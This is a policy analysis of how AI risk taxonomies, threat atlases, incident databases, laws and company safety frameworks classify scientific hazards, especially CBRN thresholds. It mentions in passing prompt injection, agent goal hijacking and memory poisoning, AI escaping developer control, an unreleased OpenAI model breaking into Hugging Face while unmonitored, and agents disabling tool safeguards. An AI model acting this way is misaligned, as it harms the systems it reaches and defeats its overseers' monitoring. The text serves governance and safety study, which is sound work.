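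The record still names the scientific field in its text, under Tang and colleagues' headings "Scientific Domain of Agents" and "Chemical Risks", so a keyword search for "chemical" would find the record. At least for scientific hazards, searching the repository by keyword is therefore more useful than relying on its categories.

PromptRiskDB's entry for Tang and colleagues' information category, *Information Science Risks*, defines it as covering the misuse, misinterpretation and leakage of data. Here the coder did use "Other" for intent, and for entity as well, but the assigned subdomain is compromised privacy, which fits only the leakage. The definition also includes the use of language models to write malicious medical papers, which could corrupt the databases biomedical researchers rely on. That danger has little to do with privacy, and a search for misinformation or malicious use would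 miss it.

The same team's categories therefore ended up in two distant parts of the scheme, and the coder followed the rule for mixed intent in only one of the two cases. Under the repository's definitions, the biological category, which combines dangerous changes to pathogens with unethical manipulation of genetic material, would pose much the same problem as the chemical one. The physical category would be easier to place, since robots that malfunction or injure people fit "lack of capability or robustness" quite well.

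Coding the chemical record as "Other" would have followed the rule but given users even less information. It would be better to split the record into one row for weapons and another for accidents, with the full original definition in both. However, this would conflict with the policy of extracting risks as their authors present them. That policy protects against misinterpretation, but it also preserves any category that is too broad in the original paper.

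### What overlapping categories do to a ranking

The repository does not record how likely or severe its risks are. To fill that gap, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 subdomains. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

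For each risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage within five years. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

If companies and governments add no new safeguards, the two risks with the highest average probability of catastrophe are these:

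| Subdomain | Probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |

The intervals are too wide for the half-point gap between them to be meaningful. The overlap between the definitions is a larger problem. "Dangerous capabilities" includes weapons development and cyber-offence, which are the subject of the other subdomain. Saeri and colleagues explain that the other subdomain is meant to cover people who deliberately use AI as a weapon, whereas "dangerous capabilities" is meant to cover capabilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both".

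One fear can therefore raise two entries in the ranking. If A is a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and B is a catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks, the probability of at least one of them is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The experts were not asked about the last term. The combined probability would be 21.5% if every scenario they imagined for B was also one for A, and 42.5% if the scenarios did not overlap. The figures could reflect one large worry that appears twice or two separate worries of similar size, and these would call for quite different budgets.

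Rankings also depend on how finely the categories are divided. If the questionnaire had separated weapons from cyberattacks, the experts might have given 11% to weapons and 12% to cyberattacks, with a 2% chance of both. The combined probability would still be 21%, but each new category would rank below power centralisation (18.0%) and false information (12.8%), even though the experts' views were the same.

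The study's other ranking has the same weakness. Every expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. An expert worried about bioweapons could choose either category, splitting the vote, or both, counting the same concern twice. The share of experts who chose at least one category could be anywhere from 26.8% to 48.4%.

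None of this makes the study useless. Experts put both risks near the top, and they still gave each a 12% chance of catastrophe on the assumption that companies and governments make pragmatic efforts at mitigation. That is fair evidence that this group of specialists regards large-scale misuse as serious. (The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues note that such people tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.)

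The 21.0% covers more than the risk of AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count towards it. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the category covers very different threats, from state programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing ordinary tools. They did not split it because the experts were already rating 24 risks in two scenarios and answering questions about who was vulnerable and who was responsible.

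### Threat atlases

Threat atlases usually concentrate on how an attacker would cause harm, or on which part of a system a risk comes from.

The best-known threat atlas is ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. It follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. A *tactic* is what an attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, such as getting into a system, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. Each technique is numbered and linked to defences, and case studies describe attacks as a series of steps.

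One technique is direct prompt injection, in which a user types instructions meant to make a language model misbehave. PromptRiskDB's *Direct* reproduces the entry with the label "realized", meaning the technique has been used in practice. It links the technique to two defences, one of which is logging the system's activity. Some other techniques have only the label "feasible". The case studies similarly separate real incidents from exercises. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference* lists a 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, as an incident. It lists work by Brown University researchers on OpenAI's GPT-2 as an exercise.

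ATLAS would help with only part of a laboratory accident. If an intruder injected instructions into the agent that runs a reactor, a security team could look up the injection and find defences. But ATLAS has no chemical category for the toxic vapour that followed, because it describes an attack's harm in terms such as financial, reputational or societal. If the agent overheated the reactor by its own mistake, the team would have no technique to look up, because there would be no attacker.

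IBM's AI Risk Atlas covers accidents as well as attacks. It groups risks by whether they originate in the training data, the user's input, the model's output, or non-technical matters such as governance and law, with a further group for risks from agents. It also labels each risk as old, amplified by generative AI, or created by it. A false statement about a chemical's toxicity would belong with the output risks, and so would the deliberate use of a model to hurt people, whatever the weapon. An agent's harmful action in a laboratory would go into the agentic group. Grouping risks by origin resembles Tang and colleagues' division by module and is useful to developers for the same reason. MIT's repository includes the atlas among its 74 documents, so the atlas's risks have a second set of labels there.

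OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, published a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. The list includes hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools, abusing its access rights, poisoning its memory, and failures that spread from one agent to another. All of these could happen to an AI scientist or to an agent that books flights, and the list does not distinguish the two. That is sensible for a programmer, who would fix a memory-poisoning flaw in much the same way for both. It is less helpful for deciding which system to fix first, since the consequences in a laboratory may be far worse.

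### Joining the lists together

Someone responsible for an automated laboratory might want to go from a chemical risk to the attacks that could cause it, and then to a list of defences. No single catalogue covers all of this, so several projects connect existing ones with *crosswalks*, which are tables or graphs that link the categories of one taxonomy to those of another.

IBM's Atlas Nexus, an open-source example, stores several taxonomies in a graph, including IBM's own, MIT's and OWASP's list for language models, and connects risks to resources such as benchmarks and recommended actions. Each link between two categories is labelled using a standard vocabulary from library and web science: exact match, close match, broader, narrower or related.

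The type of relation determines what a user may infer. If X exactly matches Y, and Y exactly matches Z, then X matches Z. This inference does not hold for close matches, because small differences add up over several links. It fails almost completely for "related" links.

Tang and colleagues' chemical category and MIT's weapons subdomain overlap, but neither contains the other. The subdomain covers many other weapons, while the chemical category includes accidental releases, which fall outside the subdomain. The link between them should therefore be labelled "related" rather than "broader". Suppose the crosswalk also links IBM's entry for dangerous uses of a model to MIT's subdomain. A program that followed both links and ignored their types would classify a leaking reactor as a dangerous use, and might recommend a filter for malicious prompts instead of a better valve.

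There are two main ways to build a crosswalk. One is to compare every taxonomy with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n taxonomies, or 2,701 for the 74 documents in MIT's repository. The other is to link each taxonomy to a common hub, which takes only 74 comparisons but loses any distinction missing from the hub.

MIT uses the hub method. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website that brings together the group's data on risks, incidents and governance documents. A user picks one of the 24 subdomains and sees the entries for it from every dataset. Michaels and colleagues say the site places the datasets side by side and leaves readers to draw the connections. They also warn that the governance data leans towards US sources. Because the hub has no scientific fields, a user who wants to compare laws on biological weapons with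 incidents involving such weapons has to start with the whole weapons and cyberattacks subdomain and search within it.

PromptRiskDB connects individual MIT risks to ATLAS techniques and defences, and also includes MITRE's ATT&CK and two US government lists of software vulnerabilities. It builds its pages automatically from copies of these public datasets and stored links between them. Risks are linked to defences only through attack techniques.

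Scientific hazards often lack links to attack techniques or defences. The page on chemical risks has one linked technique and the page on information science risks has six, but neither has any defences. PromptRiskDB's *CBRN*, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, has no techniques at all. Zero defences means only that no ATLAS defence is connected to the risk through a linked attack, not that nothing can be done about the risk. Ventilation, gas detectors and restrictions on buying dangerous materials could not appear, because the site does not draw on any catalogue of them.

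The links also inherit MIT's coding. PromptRiskDB's *Security threats*, a record about help with cyberattacks, weapons and security breaches, has the same subdomain, the same causal codes and the same number of linked techniques and defences as "Chemical Risks". Apart from the wording, little on the two pages distinguishes a chemical hazard from a computer intrusion.

### How incident databases record sector and harm

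Unlike risk databases, which record what might happen, incident databases record events that have happened, and their categories have to fit events that their designers did not anticipate.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026), a typical entry, describes a robot that collided with an elderly person and injured them. The entry lists the industry as "Robots, sensors, and IT hardware", the affected group as the general public and the harm as physical injury. It also has fields for the OECD's AI principles and the system's task. An AI-generated note explains that the event counts as an incident rather than a hazard because the malfunction directly harmed someone. The monitor thus uses "hazard" for an event that could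 have led to harm, which is narrower than the usual meaning in safety engineering.

The industry label in this entry describes the kind of product involved rather than the setting, a public demonstration. The same practice could file a robot's chemical spill in a laboratory under robotics, with nothing to show that chemicals were involved. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes an accident during a laboratory test. A Unitree H1 robot hanging from a crane began to thrash about, brought the crane down and narrowly missed the technicians nearby. An open container of acid in the room would have made the accident much more dangerous, but a coder would have to mention that in the summary because the industry and harm type labels could not convey it.

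Other collections use different facets. The MIT group's tracker lets users filter incidents by risk area, type and severity of harm, number of people affected, alleged developer, date and effect on national security. It assigns each incident to one risk area, although Michaels and colleagues point out that many incidents span several. The AI Incident Database, an independent collection of reported harms, has also adopted MIT's taxonomy. Its *MIT* page describes an earlier version with 23 subdomains, so its counts are not exactly comparable with those of a database that uses 24.

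The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, covers only incidents involving agents. Every record has a permanent number and a sentence quoted from a source. It also lists what the agent did, how it came to do it, what it had access to, whether a safeguard existed and worked, and whether anyone was harmed. These details explain causes better than an industry label does, and they would suit an accident in a self-driving laboratory rather well. Enkrypt AI deliberately excludes cases in which a model only said something. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice about a chemical and a person followed it, the case would probably have to go into a different database from a case in which a robot made the same mistake.

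## Which scientific fields do laws and company safety frameworks single out?

Laws and company safety policies attach consequences to a hazard, such as extra tests or a delay before release, whereas a risk database only has to describe it. The main Western laws and codes name all four CBRN fields together. Companies often start from the same four, but most of their detailed thresholds concern only chemistry and biology, and some concern biology alone. None of the main frameworks has a threshold for materials science or for any branch of physics outside radiological and nuclear weapons.

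### Laws and official guidance

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to CSET, these providers must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. If a risk is too high, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable.

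The European code defines CBRN risk broadly, as the risk of enabling "attacks or accidents", although the term normally implies a deliberate attack. Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A danger from a new material could therefore come under the code, but only if the provider identified it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has no such open-ended duty. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Large developers must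 publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage these risks. The law covers all four CBRN fields in one clause, with no separate test for any of them.

Official guidance is looser. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative AI Profile* in July 2024. The profile lists 12 risks, including "CBRN information or capabilities", and suggests actions for each, but it is voluntary and has no capability thresholds. Version 2.0 of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, instead groups nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, without mentioning radiological weapons separately. Because it includes missiles, the Chinese list also covers aerospace engineering, which the Western lists leave out.

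### How companies narrow the list

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a company safety policy with capability thresholds in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. So when a company's list of dangerous sciences agrees with a legal one, the two judgements are not independent.

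OpenAI has changed its list of fields twice. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, put all CBRN threats in one category. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracked only biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it had moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a research category for areas that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. In 2026, it covered all four fields again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code. That document's definition of CBRN risk, including the reference to accidents, follows the EU's almost word for word.

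Naming all four fields again did not mean treating them equally. OpenAI writes that it builds safeguards mainly for biological and chemical threats, and that it gives priority to biological tests because biological threats could be more severe. The list also shrinks within the framework's three tiers of CBRN capability:

- Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than a search engine, or that give minor help to experts, and it names no field.
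- Tier 2 covers models that enable somebody with basic technical training to create known biological or chemical threats.
- Tier 3 covers models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, for which the example is a biological agent. It also covers models that can run the whole process of making a biological threat through tools and equipment, without human intervention.

Unlike Tang and colleagues' classification of AI scientists, Tier 3 therefore separates advice from execution, but only for biology. An agent that could make a chemical weapon in an automated laboratory would clearly reach the tier only if the weapon was new.

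Anthropic's documents show the same narrowing. In May 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons of any kind. Its current voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two weapons thresholds, both limited to chemical and biological weapons. Its compliance document for SB 53, however, covers all four CBRN fields. In a June 2026 proposal for new legislation, Anthropic (2026) listed biological weapons as one of four risk categories but did not include chemical weapons.

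Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) groups the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields together. A model reaches the main CBRN threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale in a set of "reference scenarios". The framework does not describe these scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include, for example, a radiological attack. Google could satisfy this wording with tests that focus on one field.

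Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. For biological threats and other areas, it sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. In the accompanying tests, the two organisations assessed biological and chemical risks together.

| Framework | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear | What a category triggers |
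|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In CBRN group | In CBRN group | In CBRN group | In CBRN group | Assessment and safeguards until the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | In CBRN group | In CBRN group | In CBRN group | In CBRN group | A published plan for managing the risk |
| NIST profile (2024) | In CBRN group | In CBRN group | In CBRN group | In CBRN group | Voluntary actions |
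| China's framework 2.0 (2025) | Named | Named | Not named separately | Named, with missiles | Recommended precautions |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia (2025) | Tested with biology | Yellow and red lines | None | None | Stronger safeguards at yellow, suspension at red |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Tier 2 | Tiers 2 and 3 | Named, no specific tier | Named, no specific tier | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable |
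| Anthropic, voluntary policy | Two thresholds shared with biology | Two thresholds shared with chemistry | None | None | Filters, access controls and security for the model |
| Google | One shared threshold and one lower level | Same | Same | Same | Safeguards and a risk assessment, plus a safety case at the higher level |

All of these apply only or mainly to general-purpose models. Rules have sometimes set separate, lower thresholds for specialised biological tools, as the 2023 US executive order did.

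### How a capability threshold works

To set a *capability threshold*, developers usually describe how a disastrous attack might happen, identify where the attacker would most need help, and define the threshold as the ability to give that help. Google, for example, defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths.

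Nobody can test such a threshold directly, since that would mean watching a novice try to build a weapon. Developers instead rely on indirect measures, such as questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI says some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. When the tests are inconclusive, the company also considers expert red-teaming and outside evaluations before making an overall judgement.

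OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The agent could research a subject over many steps, operate a web browser, run code and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI announced that it would treat the launch as High capability in its biological and chemical category. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This activated the safeguards for that level, which included training the model to refuse dangerous dual-use requests and running classifiers to detect them.

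Acting without proof can be reasonable when the possible losses are very unequal. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, L the expected loss from releasing it without safeguards if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate requests that they block. The safeguards are worth having when

pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

If L is a hundred times C, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever p is above 1%. A test that leaves a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold would then justify the safeguards, even though the model probably has not crossed it.

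OpenAI's stated concern was a novice causing biological harm, but the agent also counted as High in chemistry because the two fields share a category. This bundling extends biology's safeguards to chemistry. However, a developer that tested mainly for biology could miss an advance in chemistry, and the shared category could conceal the lack of chemical testing.

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. It applied stronger protections to its most advanced model before determining that they were necessary, partly to be ready in advance and partly to start improving them. Its threshold then covered all CBRN weapons, so the precaution formally extended to nuclear and radiological weapons.

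Cyber capabilities are easier to demonstrate than biological ones, because researchers can let a model attack copies of real software but cannot let it help a novice make a pathogen. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model because it might have reached Critical, the company's highest level for cybersecurity. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical in any category. The relative ease of testing cyber capabilities is probably one reason why the biological decisions of 2025 rested on precaution, while the Astra decision rested on tests of the capability itself.

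### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

A threshold only matters if something follows from it, and the consequences vary more between companies than between scientific fields.

Google's framework has two CBRN levels. The lower one, which Google DeepMind (2025) added in April 2026, covers attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches it needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk before external release. The higher level also requires a safety case. Google recommends protecting the weights of a model at this level (the numbers that store what it has learned) at "security level 2+", on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

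Google's framework recommends the same security level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, though for different reasons. For CBRN, Google argues that a leaked model could be highly damaging because some of these threats are hard to defend against, but that the people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. The strictest levels, 3 and 4, apply only to models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

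Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers known types of weapon. A model at this level gets classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls that exempt trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security for its weights. The higher threshold covers novel weapons. It applies when a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred specialists. At this level, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

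These commitments have weakened in one respect. GovAI recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the world may become less safe because the least careful developers then set the pace. That could be true, but under the new version, crossing a threshold no longer guarantees the strongest response in the document.

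Google's framework has a related weakness. When deciding whether to release a model, the company may consider whether other public models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This is sensible for a single decision, but if two companies with similar models both reason this way, each can use the other's model to justify releasing its own.

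### How a field gets onto the list

OpenAI has published the most explicit rule for selecting which capabilities to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm meets all five criteria of being plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Other developers use different words but mostly consider similar factors, namely how bad the harm could be, whether there is a believable path to it, and how much AI adds.

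Laws and company frameworks differ greatly in how severe a harm must be to qualify. SB 53's threshold starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19.

A higher threshold for harm covers fewer sciences. A dirty bomb in a city centre might well cause more than $1 billion of contamination, which would count under SB 53, but it would be unlikely to kill thousands of people. This may partly explain why the law names radiological weapons and OpenAI's voluntary framework does not track them. Even chemical weapons may not meet a threshold set at the scale of COVID-19. Anthropic's threshold mentions them, but chemicals do not spread from person to person, and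 it is hard to think of one that could cause that much harm.

Counting injuries also matters for chemistry. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed fewer than 20 people but injured more than a thousand, so it would easily exceed SB 53's threshold. OpenAI's legal framework gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example of severe harm, but the example does not include serious injuries.

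Developers need a baseline to judge how much AI adds. SB 53 excludes harm from information that is already publicly available in a similar form. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

Comparing each new model with a baseline fixed at a past date keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed. If each of five models makes a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the model before it, the fifth adds only 10% over its predecessor but 61% over the original baseline (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Google partly undoes this protection by considering other companies' models in its release decisions, because the comparison then moves with the industry.

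Most laboratory accidents fail the severity criterion. An explosion or a toxic release in a laboratory rarely hurts more than a few people, and such accidents happened long before AI. Together, though, they could cause more expected harm than a rare catastrophe. In an invented example, if AI raised the yearly probability of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be 100 deaths a year. If automated laboratories caused 150 additional accidents a year, each killing one person, the expected harm would be 150 deaths, but no single accident would come near the legal threshold. The frameworks are designed to prevent catastrophes, and ordinary safety law is supposed to deal with the accidents.

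The word "accidents" in the EU code and OpenAI's legal framework has a limited effect. It would cover a pathogen that escaped during legitimate research, if the consequences were large enough. But OpenAI's tiers measure how much a model helps people create threats, not how often an AI scientist makes dangerous mistakes, so a very accident-prone agent could remain in tier 1.

Materials science is left out because it has few independent routes to mass harm. A toxic new material is classed as a chemical hazard, and one useful as a weapon component is classed by the type of weapon. Most of physics is left out for a similar reason, since a model that excels at astronomy or optics gives an attacker no obvious way to kill thousands of people.

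Nuclear physics clearly meets the severity criterion but meets the others less easily. OpenAI notes that much of the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Advice from a model provides neither the material nor the equipment. OpenAI also writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This is one reason the company cannot measure the risk, but it does not show that the risk is low.

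One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. This would bring much of physics and engineering into the policy. But of these fields, Anthropic tests only for AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess. Anthropic also argues that automated AI research could quickly bring about all the other threats.

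### The argument over a short list

The strongest reason for a short list is that, for each category, a developer needs specialists to describe the threats, tests that track them and safeguards that work. Few people understand both virology and language models, so a company with twenty categories might produce twenty shallow assessments. A short list also makes it easier for a regulator to check what a company has done.

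Each category also creates problems for users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made its model Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests. The company wanted the filters to stop catching harmless work, but it continued to block dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. Chemists also use toxicology to learn which substances to keep away from people, so a filter for that field can get in the way of preventing accidents. Adding filters for materials science or physics would create more of these problems, perhaps with little reduction in risk.

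One argument against a short list is that developers may have guessed wrong about which fields to include. OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity since 2023, yet one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If a developer can misjudge a category it tracks, it could more easily overlook a science it does not track.

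Leaving a field out of a framework can also become self-confirming. A company with no radiological threshold has less reason to run radiological tests, and without tests it will find no evidence that it needs a threshold. The measurability criterion makes this problem worse, because it can exclude a danger that is serious but hard to study. OpenAI's research category partly addresses the problem, since the company has said it will continue to develop threat models for nuclear and radiological risks and consult national security agencies about them.

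Companies decide which fields receive detailed thresholds, and a longer list means more work and slower releases for them, so they have an incentive to keep it short. This does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic narrowed its list for commercial reasons, and there are good technical reasons for putting biology first. But the incentive is a reason to have someone outside the company review what it leaves out, as the evaluation of Microsoft's policy did for persuasion and loss of control.

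The EU requires providers to assess four specified risks and look for others. This seems better than either a short list or a long one, because it concentrates effort where the reasons for concern are clearest without treating the other sciences as safe. Its weak point is the duty to look for other risks. Providers know they must test for CBRN risks, but nobody has set a threshold for risks that have not been identified, so it would be difficult to tell a brief search from a thorough one.

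### Where scientific hazards sit in broader surveys

Two surveys with wider aims give scientific fields a smaller role. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Biological and chemical weapons come under malicious use, along with cyberattacks and manipulation. An AI scientist that released a toxic gas by mistake would belong under malfunctions, with other failures of reliability. This division has a place for the accidents that CBRN thresholds omit, but it puts hazards from the same science in different chapters, much as the MIT repository does.

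MIT and CSET have also mapped more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover, using the repository's 24 subdomains. A policymaker can use the map to see, for example, whether laws and standards deal with privacy more often than with competition between developers. The map is much less useful for comparing scientific fields, because the repository puts every kind of weapon in the same subdomain as cyberattacks.

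The number of documents is a poor measure of protection. SB 53 and a voluntary guide each count as one, although only SB 53 is binding. The EU code covers all four CBRN fields in a single entry, while Anthropic's documents could add several entries that mostly repeat each other.

### Limits on general capability

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that does not depend on listing dangerous fields. Developers would agree on levels for how far AI may surpass human abilities in general, and would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026), the first level would focus on whether people can monitor what a system does, but the proposal leaves open who would verify this.

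Such a limit would cover materials science, optics and sciences that do not exist yet, because it does not require anyone to predict where the danger will come from. It would also suit risks such as deception or loss of control, which do not belong to any science. The Hugging Face incident is a fair argument for such a limit, since OpenAI had underestimated a model and therefore failed to monitor it.

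The difficulty is measuring general ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), it is

PP = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. A lower figure means better prediction.

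Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make an agent much better at using tools without making it much better at predicting text.

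Perplexity averaged over all text is also a poor guide to scientific hazards, because it reveals little about any one field. Suppose virology makes up 0.1% of the text in a test, and a new model halves its perplexity on that part while staying the same elsewhere. Its overall perplexity is multiplied by exp(−0.001 × ln 2) ≈ 0.9993, a fall of about 0.07%. A developer would probably dismiss the change as noise, even though the model had become much better at predicting text in the subject that most worries biosecurity specialists.

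A biological threshold is designed to detect that change, and it also helps the developer choose which experts to call and which requests to filter. But it would miss a model that became better at everything, including things no list mentions. The two kinds of limit therefore work best together. A general limit could determine when a developer must stop and examine a model, and field-specific thresholds could determine what the examination includes.

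## Why is biology divided more finely than chemistry, physics or nuclear science?

AI frameworks usually treat chemistry, nuclear science and radiological hazards as one category each, if they include them at all. Researchers have divided biology much further, by kind of AI system, type of biological tool, attacker's skill and stage of attack. Most of the difference probably arises because some pathogens spread from person to person, much biological data and software is public, and governments had already classified risky biological experiments before AI developers needed categories. Philanthropic money has also paid for much of the work, which makes it hard to tell how much of the extra detail reflects extra danger.

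### Language models, biological tools and agents

A general-purpose language model can explain biology to someone who knows little about it. A *biological AI tool* is a specialised model trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, rather than mainly on text. It might predict a protein's shape or design a new protein. These tools are also dual use. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also be misused to make a virus bind better to cells.

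The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 50 experts, describes two dangers. Language models may spread existing knowledge to more people (diffusion), and specialised tools may let skilled people do things that no one could do before (amplification). These dangers need different safeguards, because training a chatbot to refuse a novice's questions doesn't stop an expert from downloading an open tool and running it on a private computer. The Federation therefore advises policymakers against importing a "one-size-fits-all approach" from the control of weapons of mass destruction, the field in which the CBRN grouping originated.

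An AI agent that operates biological tools could pose both dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, examined this combination in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Many biological tools are hard to use without training in both biology and computing. An agent that chooses the tool, prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs would remove much of that difficulty for a novice. It could also help an expert combine several tools in a project too complex to manage by hand. A language model that cannot design proteins and a design tool that only specialists can operate might each look fairly safe when tested separately, but be more dangerous together.

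The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between novices, experts, and AI agents that act with little human involvement. Including agents adds the risk of loss of control, which is usually left out of CBRN categories because they assume a human attacker. Its brief also warns that safeguards built into a biological tool may not be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. Developers would have to monitor the whole sequence of tool calls and code, because each request could look harmless on its own.

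Researchers also divide the tools themselves. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified more than 1,100 biological AI tools released since 2019. They assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools in detail and rated 13 "Red", according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. They considered how easily someone could misuse each tool, and how mature and freely available it was. The single label "biological" would hide the difference between tools that only label or display existing data and those that design something new, which are much more worrying.

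### Attackers and stages of an attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is GovAI's most detailed work on the subject. It sorts threats by four facets: five levels of attacker, five kinds of biological agent, four ways of acquiring the agent and four routes to harm. That allows 400 combinations, although some make little sense. The attackers range from a few people with no more than an undergraduate degree to a world-class team with a budget of billions of dollars.

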